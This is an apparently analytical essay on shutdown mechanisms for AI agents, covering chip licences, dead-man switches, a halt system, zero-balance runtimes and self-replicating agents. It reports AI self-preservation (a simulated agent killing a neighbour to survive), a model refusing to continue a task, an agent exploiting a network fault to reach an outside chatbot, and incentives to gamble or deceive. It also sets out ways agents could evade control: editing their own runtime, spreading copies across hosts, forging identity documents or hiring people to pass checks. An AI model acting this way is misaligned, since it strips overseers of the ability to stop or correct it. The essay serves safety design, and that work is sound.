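A chip that needs licence renewals depends on whoever issues them. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing keys, all the licensed chips would eventually stop working permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Licences that last for days would also leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device.

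Coercion is harder to prevent. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, so that a thief can't forge one with a single stolen key. But this rule makes licences easier to withhold. If six of nine regulators have to sign, a forger needs six keys, while someone who wants to shut chips down needs to pressure only four regulators into refusing. If five have to sign, forgery takes five keys and a shutdown takes five refusals. No arrangement of keys protects a chip's owner if the regulators themselves decide to stop renewing its licence, because the licence exists to give them that power.

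Another objection is that the chip's owner can tamper with it. An owner might install older firmware that has no licence check. Many chips can already prevent this by storing the lowest permitted version number in a counter that can only increase. But if a permitted version has a flaw, an owner who never updates can exploit it indefinitely.

Petrie's 2025 design makes physical tampering harder by putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each controlling a necessary part of the chip's work. Every block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence can't be reused. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie bases this argument on the design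 and had no finished chip to test it on.

Even if the argument is right, operating licences give limited protection against a single agent. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. An attack that costs too much to repeat 10,000 times may be affordable for one server, and one server can be enough to run an agent.

The last objection is that chips have already been sold without the mechanism. A firmware update could add licensing to some of them, and Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a demonstration would take three months and a sturdier version six. Governments could make the update a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Those conditions might persuade a large company that buys chips every year, but a smuggler could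 keep the old firmware.

### A timer on the power supply and a halt order

A simpler dead-man switch, proposed on an AI safety forum, needs no licences. It would run the power for a group of AI chips through a mechanical timer. If nobody reset the timer within, for example, a week, the switch would stop nearly all processing, leaving only enough to prevent permanent damage to the model.

One reader objected that the timer would control only the machines wired to it, so developers would also have to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. This objection is sound and applies equally to chip licences. The reader added that anyone who could guarantee that the model wouldn't copy itself had probably solved AI alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and no longer needed the switch. That goes too far, because a network barrier can block copying regardless of the model's goals.

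Another reader worried that the person who resets the timer could blackmail an AI that wanted to survive. The proposal's author agreed that this deserved thought. The author answered doubts that any switch could contain a superintelligence by saying the idea was meant for the less capable systems that come before one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a stop that a person or system must order. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains the steps. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. When the job next calls the model, the software running the model checks the job's status and refuses the call if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software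 temporarily stores earlier permissions.

Control Room also has a dead-man switch. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if the system itself goes down, so an outage halts every connected job. A lack of response from the staff does not halt any.

Giving the order to stop an agent can take much longer than carrying it out. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference.

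Control Room lets a job continue unless it has marked the job as stopped. An agent runtime could use the same check with the opposite default, refusing every model call unless it has a record that the agent is funded. A missed payment would then stop the agent just as a halt order would, and the sponsor could still order it to stop sooner.

### How often a missed signal stops a funded agent

With that default, a lost message can stop an agent whose sponsor has paid. Suppose the billing service sends a heartbeat, a regular signal confirming that the agent is funded, once a minute. If each heartbeat independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that any given three all fail is:

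0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, but the agent receives 1,440 heartbeats a day. On average, the first three failures in a row occur after 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 heartbeats, or about 701 days. The table compares this with rules that trigger after fewer failures.

| Misses in a row before stopping | Chance for any given run | Average time to a false stop | Time from last heartbeat to stop |
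|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 minutes | 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 days | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 701 days | 3 minutes |

Waiting for three missed heartbeats triples the time an unfunded agent keeps running. That seems acceptable for so few false stops, but the calculation is valid only if one missed heartbeat doesn't make the next more likely. In real networks, a cut cable or an overloaded server blocks every heartbeat until somebody fixes it.

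Suppose the same 1% of heartbeats fail, but only because of ten-minute outages that occur once every 1,000 minutes on average. Each outage blocks ten heartbeats in a row, so the three-miss rule stops the agent every time. False stops occur about every 17 hours instead of every 701 days. Waiting for a fourth or fifth miss doesn't help, because the agent has to tolerate more than ten minutes without a heartbeat.

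A sponsor should therefore base the time allowed without contact on how long outages last, rather than on the share of messages that fail. Renewing licences early also helps chips survive outages. If a chip's licence lasts seven days and its owner renews it daily, the chip keeps running through any outage shorter than six days, but it can also run for up to a week after its last renewal.

If a thousand agents depend on one billing service, a long outage can stop them all. A second service on a separate network would reduce that risk, but if both services read sponsors' payment records from the same database, a fault there could still stop every agent.

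## Conway Automaton: a runtime that stops at a zero balance

In Conway Automaton, an open-source agent runtime from early 2026, the agent buys its own computing and stops when it can no longer pay. The agent is therefore responsible for its own renewal, whereas chip licences and funding heartbeats rely on someone outside the agent to renew them.

According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's README, a creator installs the runtime, names the agent and writes its founding instruction, the "genesis prompt". The runtime then generates a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent. The agent pays with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer holds dollars to keep each coin worth about $1. Its main supplier is Conway Cloud, which sells machines and model calls for prepaid credit. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, from the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, explains that no human has to register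 an account or approve the purchases.

The heartbeat is a background scheduler inside the runtime, not a signal from a sponsor. It runs between the agent's turns and while the agent sleeps, checking the agent's health and credit and sending out status messages.

### Four levels and a wallet

The agent's credit balance determines its "survival tier":

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| normal | Uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat |
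| low_compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops inessential tasks |
| critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue |
| dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, an unverified account by Tiphis that presents itself as the work of an agent on Conway Cloud, recommends low-compute mode below $1 and distress signals below ten cents. At $4.42 a day, the lamp shop's agent would have about five and a half hours left at $1 and 33 minutes at ten cents. A slower heartbeat is risky at that point, because an agent that checked its credit only once an hour could pass through the whole critical level between two checks.

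While the wallet has money, the runtime reportedly buys more credit automatically, at least $5 at a time, and it reportedly gives an agent with no credit an hour before marking it dead. Neither feature appears in the README's account of the levels, and Tiphis writes that there is no grace period.

A $5 purchase would run the shop agent for about 27 hours. This kind of top-up is safer than charging a credit card, because the wallet holds only what people have paid in or the agent has earned. But if the minimum purchase is $5 and the wallet holds $4.90, the agent can run out of credit with that money unspent. If the host refuses unpaid model calls, the agent also can't use the hour at zero to settle anything, although its creator can use it to send money.

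A successful agent can also start children. It rents a new machine, puts money into the child's own wallet, writes its genesis prompt and lets it run. The money leaves the parent's wallet, so parent and child can't both spend it. If the shop agent has $20 and gives $5 to each of three children, the children can keep running on their own balances after the parent runs out. An owner who wants all four to stop has to deal with four wallets. In KeyKOS, where each meter draws on the one above it, the children would have stopped with their parent.

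### What the last ten cents pay for

At the critical level, the agent spends its last money trying to survive. If the shop agent had ten cents left and an unconfirmed refund for order 311, it would look for income. The runtime's instructions for the four levels don't include checking the refund, writing to the customer or leaving the owner a list of unfinished tasks.

At Claude Haiku 4.5's prices, an agent can read 20,000 tokens and write 2,000 for three cents, which should be enough to query the payment company and write a short handover. The problem is that by the time the agent reaches the critical level, it has switched to a cheaper model and dropped tasks it considers inessential, which might include keeping records. A less capable model then has to deal with a payment that may already have gone out. A wind-down should start while the agent can still afford the model that did the work.

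The runtime's policy engine is an obvious place to enforce a wind-down reserve. Conway Research's *CLAUDE.md*, a developer guide that a contributor proposed in February 2026, describes how the engine checks each tool call before the runtime executes it. The engine's rules already include a minimum reserve and transfer limits, and another rule could release the reserve only for wind-down tasks.

Tiphis is an example of an agent seeking revenue. It reports a balance of about $7.61, says its main income comes from articles written for tips, and ends by giving a wallet address for tips. This is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone who was relying on the agent's earlier work.

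### Which parts of the stop the agent can edit

Conway Cloud can refuse to supply a machine or answer a model call when the agent has no credit, and the agent can't change this from its own machine. The rest of the ending depends on the runtime, including the levels, the change of model, the automatic purchases and the declaration of death. The agent can edit the runtime's source code while it is running, so it could change any of these.

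According to Conway Research, the agent can't modify the project's core laws, the runtime logs every change, and a rate limit slows repeated modifications. But the agent can also run shell commands on its machine. If only the runtime's editing tool protects the laws, a shell command could still change them. The protection would be stronger if changing the laws required an operating-system permission that the agent lacks.

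The policy engine is part of the same code. The contributor who wrote the guide thought the engine had been only lightly tested, and wanted to fix a fault that stopped every agent from registering its identity. The contributor suspected a rule that blocked all tools marked as dangerous, and preferred to exempt the tools agents need, including the one for editing their own files, while still blocking those that delete machines or start child agents. That may be reasonable for a self-modifying agent, but it makes the shutdown at a zero balance less secure.

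If the shop agent rewrote its runtime to report "normal" at a balance of zero, it would gain little on Conway Cloud, which would still refuse its next model call. If the creator ran Automaton on her own computer, as the installation instructions allow, Conway Cloud could still cut off the model, but the heartbeat would keep running until she stopped it.

A competing service, build or die, handles more of the shutdown outside the agent. Its page *Autonomous AI Agents* describes agents that control everything inside their virtual machine and nothing outside it. The platform runs the scheduler that wakes them and the software that connects them to models, so an agent can't give itself another turn by editing a file. When an agent runs out of money, its owner has 24 hours to rescue it with a new deposit before its death becomes permanent.

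Many more people can refill Automaton's balance. The creator can add money with a single command, customers can pay for services, and anyone who knows the wallet's address can send money to it. If the agent's files and wallet key survive on a disk, any of these payments may revive it. The creator can prevent this by removing the runtime and moving the remaining money out of the wallet.

### The case for agents that pay their way

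Conway Research sees the need to pay as an advantage. An agent has to earn money for computing by creating something that others want, and if it stops doing so, it can no longer pay to run. The README calls this "physics," not "a punishment." On this view, customers continually decide whether the agent keeps running, and an agent that nobody finds useful shuts down without anyone having to notice it. The platform "build or die" similarly argues that a limited budget discourages agents from wasting money in endless loops.

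The project also ranks avoiding harm above survival. Its first law forbids harming people, deceiving them or breaking into systems, and requires an agent not to act if it is unsure whether an action causes harm. The second requires it to earn its existence through honest work and to "accept death rather than violate Law One". Every child agent inherits these laws. An agent instructed to look for any source of revenue is therefore supposed to consider only honest ones.

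Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Bankless also reports a reply from software developer Nader Dabit, who argued that people in cryptocurrency have often made progress by building strange things before anyone saw their use. Bankless would like to see more such experiments in controlled settings, though it notes that Automaton is designed to survive rather than to complete a task.

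Customer payments are a better sign of usefulness than Marcus's tool calls, which an agent can make for itself. But they show only that customers want the agent to continue. The shop's owner may not want it to, and victims of fraud also pay. The rule about accepting death addresses fraud directly, but it works only if the model follows it when the agent's money is nearly gone.

### Vending-Bench: agents that thought they were ruined

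*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a human who tried the task once. Its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived and concluded that the business was failing. It also misread the rules as ending the run after ten days without sales. It sent out closure notices, and when the daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted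 to continue, it refused, saying the business was dead, although it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Other models made similar mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had charged it and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened the deadlines in its legal threats from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50. The threats grew more extreme as the daily fee used up its money, but the imagined debt was also getting older, so we can't tell from this run whether the shortage of money caused them.

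These breakdowns mostly began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. Backlund and Petersson also found little connection between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. The runs are therefore weak evidence that a lack of money makes agents misbehave, but better evidence that an agent can badly misjudge how close it is to the end of its run. A runtime should use its own meter to decide when to start the wind-down, and check the agent's handover against its own records.

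The simulation also had no procedure for closing a business, so after Sonnet tried to close its own, it kept receiving prompts to continue and the fee kept falling due. An agent runtime should give an agent that has finished a single action that submits the handover, stops the run and cancels the bills.

The researchers also varied the financial pressure in tests with GPT-4o mini, again with five runs per setting. Starting with $100 instead of $500 reduced sales considerably, because the agent had less time to cover its fees and place an order. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, and the agent often just waited for the next day. This result gives some support to the claim that costs keep an agent working, though it comes from one small model. The test measured units sold, not whether a poorer agent was more likely to lie or threaten.

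All these models are now several generations old. *AutoVend* (2026), published in October, tested five newer agents on a harder task, managing a network of vending machines in which every restock requires a paid visit. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules. This result measures business skill, so it doesn't show how those agents would act with one day's money left.

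### Sugarscape: the same models under two descriptions

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied shortage more directly by adapting Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Their language-model agents used one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, and died when they ran out. An agent could share energy with others or kill them and take their energy.

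In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to gather. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, or about twice as long if it killed its neighbour and took all its energy. The researchers ran this with their normal prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

In a second experiment, an agent was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through poison, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent. The table combines the two experiments.

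| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
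| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models have absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. They point out that nobody told the agents to survive, and that changing "attack and kill" to milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests. They also argue that GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" suggests it took the original situation seriously.

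The results in the table don't fit a general survival instinct very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials, yet it always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of the normal trials. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o strongly favoured its own survival in both experiments.

Avoiding the poison may also have been a sensible way to approach the task. Even the models that always obeyed advanced only about 6.7 steps on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the owner lost nothing when an agent stayed out of the poison.

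The prompt could explain much of the rest. In it, the researchers told agents that they would die without energy, described killing as a way to get some, and gave them no other purpose in the attack experiment. The researchers also asked for the agents' "thoughts and feelings" at every step. A model trained to continue human writing might produce a survival story from that prompt without wanting anything. The effect of the added sentence fits both this explanation and the researchers' own.

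The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. Chance alone would then produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

### Pressure that doesn't come from the prompt

A milder description may not remove all the pressure, because an agent can have a reason to survive even if nobody mentions death. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (Ornia et al.) analyses agents that make repeated choices with limited resources that may run out. The human who commissioned the agent doesn't face the same limit, so the two can prefer different choices. Depending on the situation, the agent may become too willing to take risks or too cautious.

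A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the shop agent can't pay for tomorrow and has time for one more job. The first earns $1 for certain. The second has a 4% chance of earning $20 and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth 80 cents on average. The owner should prefer the first, since she can always restart the agent with new money if she wants it. But only the second can keep the agent running. If the agent expects to earn *V* in later work, the second job is worth this much to it:

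0.04 × $20 + 0.04*V* = $0.80 + 0.04*V*

That is more than $1 when *V* exceeds $5. An instruction to maximise long-term profit is therefore enough to make the agent gamble, even without a description of its death. For the same reason, the agent could find it attractive to promise a customer goods that the shop doesn't have.

Telling an agent that it dies at zero may add to this pressure, and GPT-4o's results are a reason for concern. But most of the models never attacked, so the experiments don't show that the statement reliably causes misbehaviour. The pressure from the gamble is easier to remove. If nothing the agent does during the wind-down can bring it more money or time, *V* drops out of the calculation and the second job is worth only 80 cents. The runtime should therefore withdraw the agent's tools for earning, borrowing and transferring money when the wind-down begins, and the sponsor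 should keep the right to refill the balance.

### What to tell the agent

Automaton shows the agent its credit balance and survival level at every turn. A balance can help an agent pace itself, but the agent doesn't need one for most decisions. The shop agent needs to know whether it may accept another order, and the runtime can work that out from the exact balance and tell the agent. During ordinary work, the runtime could give the agent a spending limit for each task. When funding lapses, it could give the agent a list of open orders and a deadline.

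The runtime should answer truthfully if the agent asks how much money is left. An agent that can't see its balance at all might start a long job that it can't finish, or guess the balance wrongly, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

The description of the end should be equally plain. The shop agent could be told, "This run ends at 18:00. Check the open refunds and leave a list for the owner, who will take over." This describes the end as a handover. The message also has to be true, so the runtime must deliver the list to somebody who will read it. Automaton's rule that harmlessness comes before survival is worth keeping, but the agent can follow it without thinking of stopping as death.

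A sponsor can test the wording by running the same agent through the same simulated shortage with different descriptions, showing the balance in half the runs, and counting lies, threats, unauthorised payments and unfinished handovers. Five runs per version, as in Vending-Bench, would be too few to detect rare failures reliably. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five runs will show no misbehaviour. The sponsor would need 59 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

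## Self-sovereign agents: earning new money and moving to new hosts

A runtime like Automaton's, which stops an agent when its balance reaches zero, never stops an agent that earns more than it spends. If the agent can also start copies of itself on other companies' machines, no single host can end it by refusing service. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that keeps itself running this way without continuing human help. They think no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but that one could in the near term.

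### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels, each of which adds an ability:

| Level | What the agent can do | What happens when the sponsor stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with the sponsor's accounts and money | It stops |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds its own money, covers its costs and buys its own services | It continues until its host shuts it down |
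| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and starts copies of itself there | Some copies continue even if a host shuts others down |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its own code and methods | The copies continue and adapt when platforms try to block them |

The lamp shop's agent is at level 1. It would reach level 2 if it sold product descriptions to other shops, kept the payments in its own wallet and earned enough to cover its costs. It would then survive if the owner stopped paying, but not if its host deleted its machine. At level 3, it would already have copied its files, memory and wallet key to a second machine it rented from another company. At level 4, if a sales platform banned it, it could write and test new code for selling somewhere else.

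An agent doesn't have to go through the levels in this order. If a sponsor paid its bills, it could start copies of itself without earning anything. It could also avoid paying for machines by hijacking other people's computers, as criminal networks do.

One objection is that a developer who wants to make money has little reason to build an agent that nobody controls. Qu and colleagues reply that platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform may earn more reliably. They add that some developers would release such an agent as an experiment.

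How much control the developer keeps depends on who holds the money. She can cut off all the copies at once by emptying their wallet if they share one with her, but not if each copy has its own. Alternatively, each copy can keep a private wallet and send her part of any surplus above a set amount. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the surplus arrangement to appear first, because both pay the developer. But under the surplus arrangement she can't withdraw the money that keeps the copies running, so even developers who still want a return may be unable to shut the copies down by cutting off their funding.

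### When income covers the costs

An agent becomes self-funding when it breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + machines and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

The shop agent's model calls cost $2.50 a day and its runtime $1.92. Suppose outside tools add 30 cents, payment fees 3 cents and failed attempts 25 cents. The total is $5 a day, which the agent must earn on average to break even.

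An agent that spends $5 a day and earns $5 a day on average can still run out of money, because income can arrive irregularly. Suppose it has a 10% chance each day of winning a $50 job. With $25 in its wallet, it can last only five days without work. The chance of winning nothing in five days is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it will probably run out of money before its first job. With $100 it could last 20 days, and the risk would fall to about 12%. A self-funding agent therefore needs savings as well as income, and the savings also let it run longer after its income stops.

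The available evidence suggests that breaking even is difficult. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an undated account by samiopenlife, presents itself as the work of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. It reports that the agent earned $50 in 79 days, about 2% of its costs, and that all of it came from one job in the second week. Two publishing platforms closed the agent's accounts, a third limited how often it could post, and two job markets for agents produced no work.

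These figures are self-reported, and the account ends with a request to buy a $5 collection of essays. The reported spending is exactly $30 a day for 79 days, so it may be the agent's budget rather than what it spent. An agent that cost $5 a day would have come closer to breaking even, since the same $50 would have covered about 13% of its costs.

Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also report that running the model MiniMax M2.5 can cost as little as about $1 an hour. At that price, a continuous week costs about $168, so the blogging agent could have made a small profit before tools and fees. One good week doesn't show that the income would last, especially if the blogging platform objected to 2,000 automated posts.

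Agents did much worse on ordinary paid work in 2025. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from freelance projects, on which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. It also measures success without subtracting costs, and Qu and colleagues note the lack of a benchmark that measures both success and costs.

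Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be good at every kind of work, since it could survive on one profitable task or by earning money only some of the time. Money from donations or fraud also counts towards the condition, just as honest income does. An agent that adjusts its methods to maximise revenue may drift towards spam or phishing if they pay better, even if its developer never intended this. Qu and colleagues expect safety training to reduce this risk but not remove it.

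### When new copies outnumber shutdowns

For an agent that copies itself, Qu and colleagues give a second condition:

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

Suppose ten copies of an agent are running. Each copy starts an average of 0.3 new copies a week, and hosts shut down an average of 20% of the running copies each week. In the first week, about three copies start and two stop. If the number keeps growing by 10% a week, there are about 26 copies after ten weeks. If each copy instead starts an average of 0.2 new copies a week and hosts shut down 30%, the number shrinks by 10% a week, leaving three or four copies after ten weeks.

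These are averages, and a small group can disappear by chance even when the condition holds. Start with a single copy. The next event is a shutdown two times out of five and a new copy three times out of five. Let *q* be the chance that this copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. After a new copy starts, both copies have to disappear, which happens with probability *q*². Therefore:

*q* = 2/5 + (3/5)*q*²

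The solution below 1 is *q* = 2/3. A single copy and its descendants therefore disappear two times out of three, even though new copies start faster than hosts shut them down. If ten copies exist at the start, the chance that they and their descendants all disappear is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Hosts that act while there are only one or two copies have a much better chance of ending the agent.

This calculation assumes that shutdowns are independent. If all ten copies used one cloud provider, that company could shut them all down with a single decision. To avoid this, an agent would have to spread its copies across several providers, which requires more accounts and identity checks.

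Copying also costs money, so the two conditions are connected. Suppose each replacement costs $40 to set up, in addition to running costs of $35 a week. If hosts shut down 0.2 per copy each week, replacing the losses costs $8 per copy. To maintain its numbers, the group therefore needs:

weekly revenue per copy ≥ running cost + shutdown rate × replacement cost

That comes to $43 a week. If hosts acted faster and each copy lasted only a week on average, every copy would need to earn $75. Refusing service therefore makes a later funding lapse more likely, even if the agent can always find another host. The exception is an agent that steals its computing, because its replacements may cost almost nothing.

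### Renting machines and passing identity checks

An agent would need several skills to start copies so easily. *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested four: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines. The institute simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it could.

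The best of the seven models the institute tested scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The institute counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of passing. This measure is reasonable for tasks like renting a machine, where an agent can try again, but it may overstate success on an identity check, since a company can block an applicant after the first forged document.

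The models were good at using cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Some models tried to draw the card from simple shapes. They also had trouble stealing weights from realistically protected systems and setting up copies that would keep running.

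The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that several skills needed for self-replication were improving, although only in controlled, simplified environments. These included obtaining computing power and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The institute expected better image generators to improve the identity-check results substantially. It also found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Self-replication experiments in 2026 showed further progress.

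Agents' failures at identity checks in early 2025 are therefore poor evidence that such checks would stop an agent today. An agent could also pay a person to pass the check for it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents already hire people for physical tasks.

### How much money agents move

If many agents were funding themselves, some of their spending should show up on blockchains, which are public transaction records kept by many computers. The best evidence concerns x402, a payment protocol developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A program requests a service, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment, which no person has to approve.

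In an October 2026 report, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). There had been about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

The number of payments doesn't show how many came from agents, because an ordinary script can use x402 in the same way. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, tried to separate them for TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company. Hodge first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Two tests then gave a high and a low estimate of the agents' share:

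| Payments since May 2025, on three blockchains | Amount |
|---|---|
| All x402 payments | $52.7 million |
| After removing probable non-commercial payments | $25.62 million |
| High estimate for agents (7.5%) | about $1.92 million |
| Low estimate for agents (0.6%) | about $154,000 |

The high estimate includes any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The low estimate includes only those payers who also continued this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Hodge acknowledges that these tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

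Hodge also estimates that agents on x402 moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At $5 a day per agent, that would cover the running costs of 33 to 73 agents, even if they spent it on nothing else. The high estimate, spread evenly over 16 months, would support about 800 agents. Agents may pay in other ways, but x402 offers little evidence of a large population of self-funding agents.

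Chainalysis also found that about 90% of the active wallets that met its criteria received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón reports this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. If so, most of these agents are still at level 1 and would stop if their developers stopped paying. But some of the deposits could be earnings from customers, which would also count toward the 90%.

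### From a wallet to an unstoppable agent

A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent. At level 2, Qu and colleagues' agent has enough money to continue, but its host can still shut it down. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI and cryptocurrency technology are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration, but it lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two. It calls for research into which of these threats are realistic.

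Both positions can be right, because the danger comes from what developers could add to the wallet. They could add a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain's many computers, so switching off one of them doesn't stop it. They could also add a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can hide an agent's keys even from the machine's owner. With both, an agent could keep control of its money while the people who deployed it lost the ability to recover its key or withdraw its program.

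Such an agent would still need a language model. If it bought every model call from one company, that company could stop it from choosing its next action, even if nobody could shut down its wallet and contract. Any other service the agent relied on and couldn't replace would also limit its independence.

### Revival by strangers

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers what could happen to an agent on a blockchain after its owner dies. It is a work of speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore a possible future. Its central object is a fictional technical standard dated 2035.

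In their scenario, an agent freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction. The blockchain keeps its program and records, so anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. As with Automaton's wallet, this in effect gives every stranger the refill right.

Suppose the lamp shop's agent ran this way and froze with the $60 refund still open. Years after the shop closed, someone could send $20 to the old wallet out of curiosity. At $5 a day, that would pay for four days of work, and the agent might repeat the refund in that time.

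A long gap would make revival harder than the scenario suggests. The blockchain might preserve the agent's program, but its model could have been withdrawn, its keys to other services could have expired, and the shop's order system could be gone. Hu and Fangting assume that decentralised networks will sell computing and model calls, which would remove some of these obstacles. Revival after three weeks is a more immediate concern because most of these services would still be running.

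The fictional standard is meant to keep a human responsible for every agent. Each agent must have an owner and an heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a community can vote for a new steward, and if too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The agent continues by default at every stage.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard. A thief could forge a death record to take over someone's agents, and a valuable inheritance could give somebody a reason to kill the owner. In the final attack, an agent buys false identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks, and names the person it invented as heir, so it effectively inherits itself. Stronger checks would make this harder but would also make a successful forgery more valuable.

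The fictional standard rules out termination because the infrastructure has no off switch. A developer could avoid that problem by writing an end date into a contract that holds the agent's money before deployment. The contract could block all payments after that date unless the sponsor had renewed it, and a stranger's deposit wouldn't change the date. Making the contract unalterable would prevent the agent from removing the limit. The limit would apply only to money held by the contract, and it wouldn't help against a developer who wanted the agent to run forever.

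### Who can still refuse

Even an agent with money and several copies depends on services that outsiders control. The table lists the main points where these outsiders can refuse to serve the agent, and some ways around each.

| Who can refuse | What they can withhold | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Machines, storage and accounts | Rent from another company |
| Model providers | Model calls | Change provider, or run a model with freely available weights |
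| Companies that check identity | Bank, payment and cloud accounts | Forge documents or hire a person |
| Stablecoin issuers | The use of coins they have frozen | Exchange the coins for another currency beforehand |

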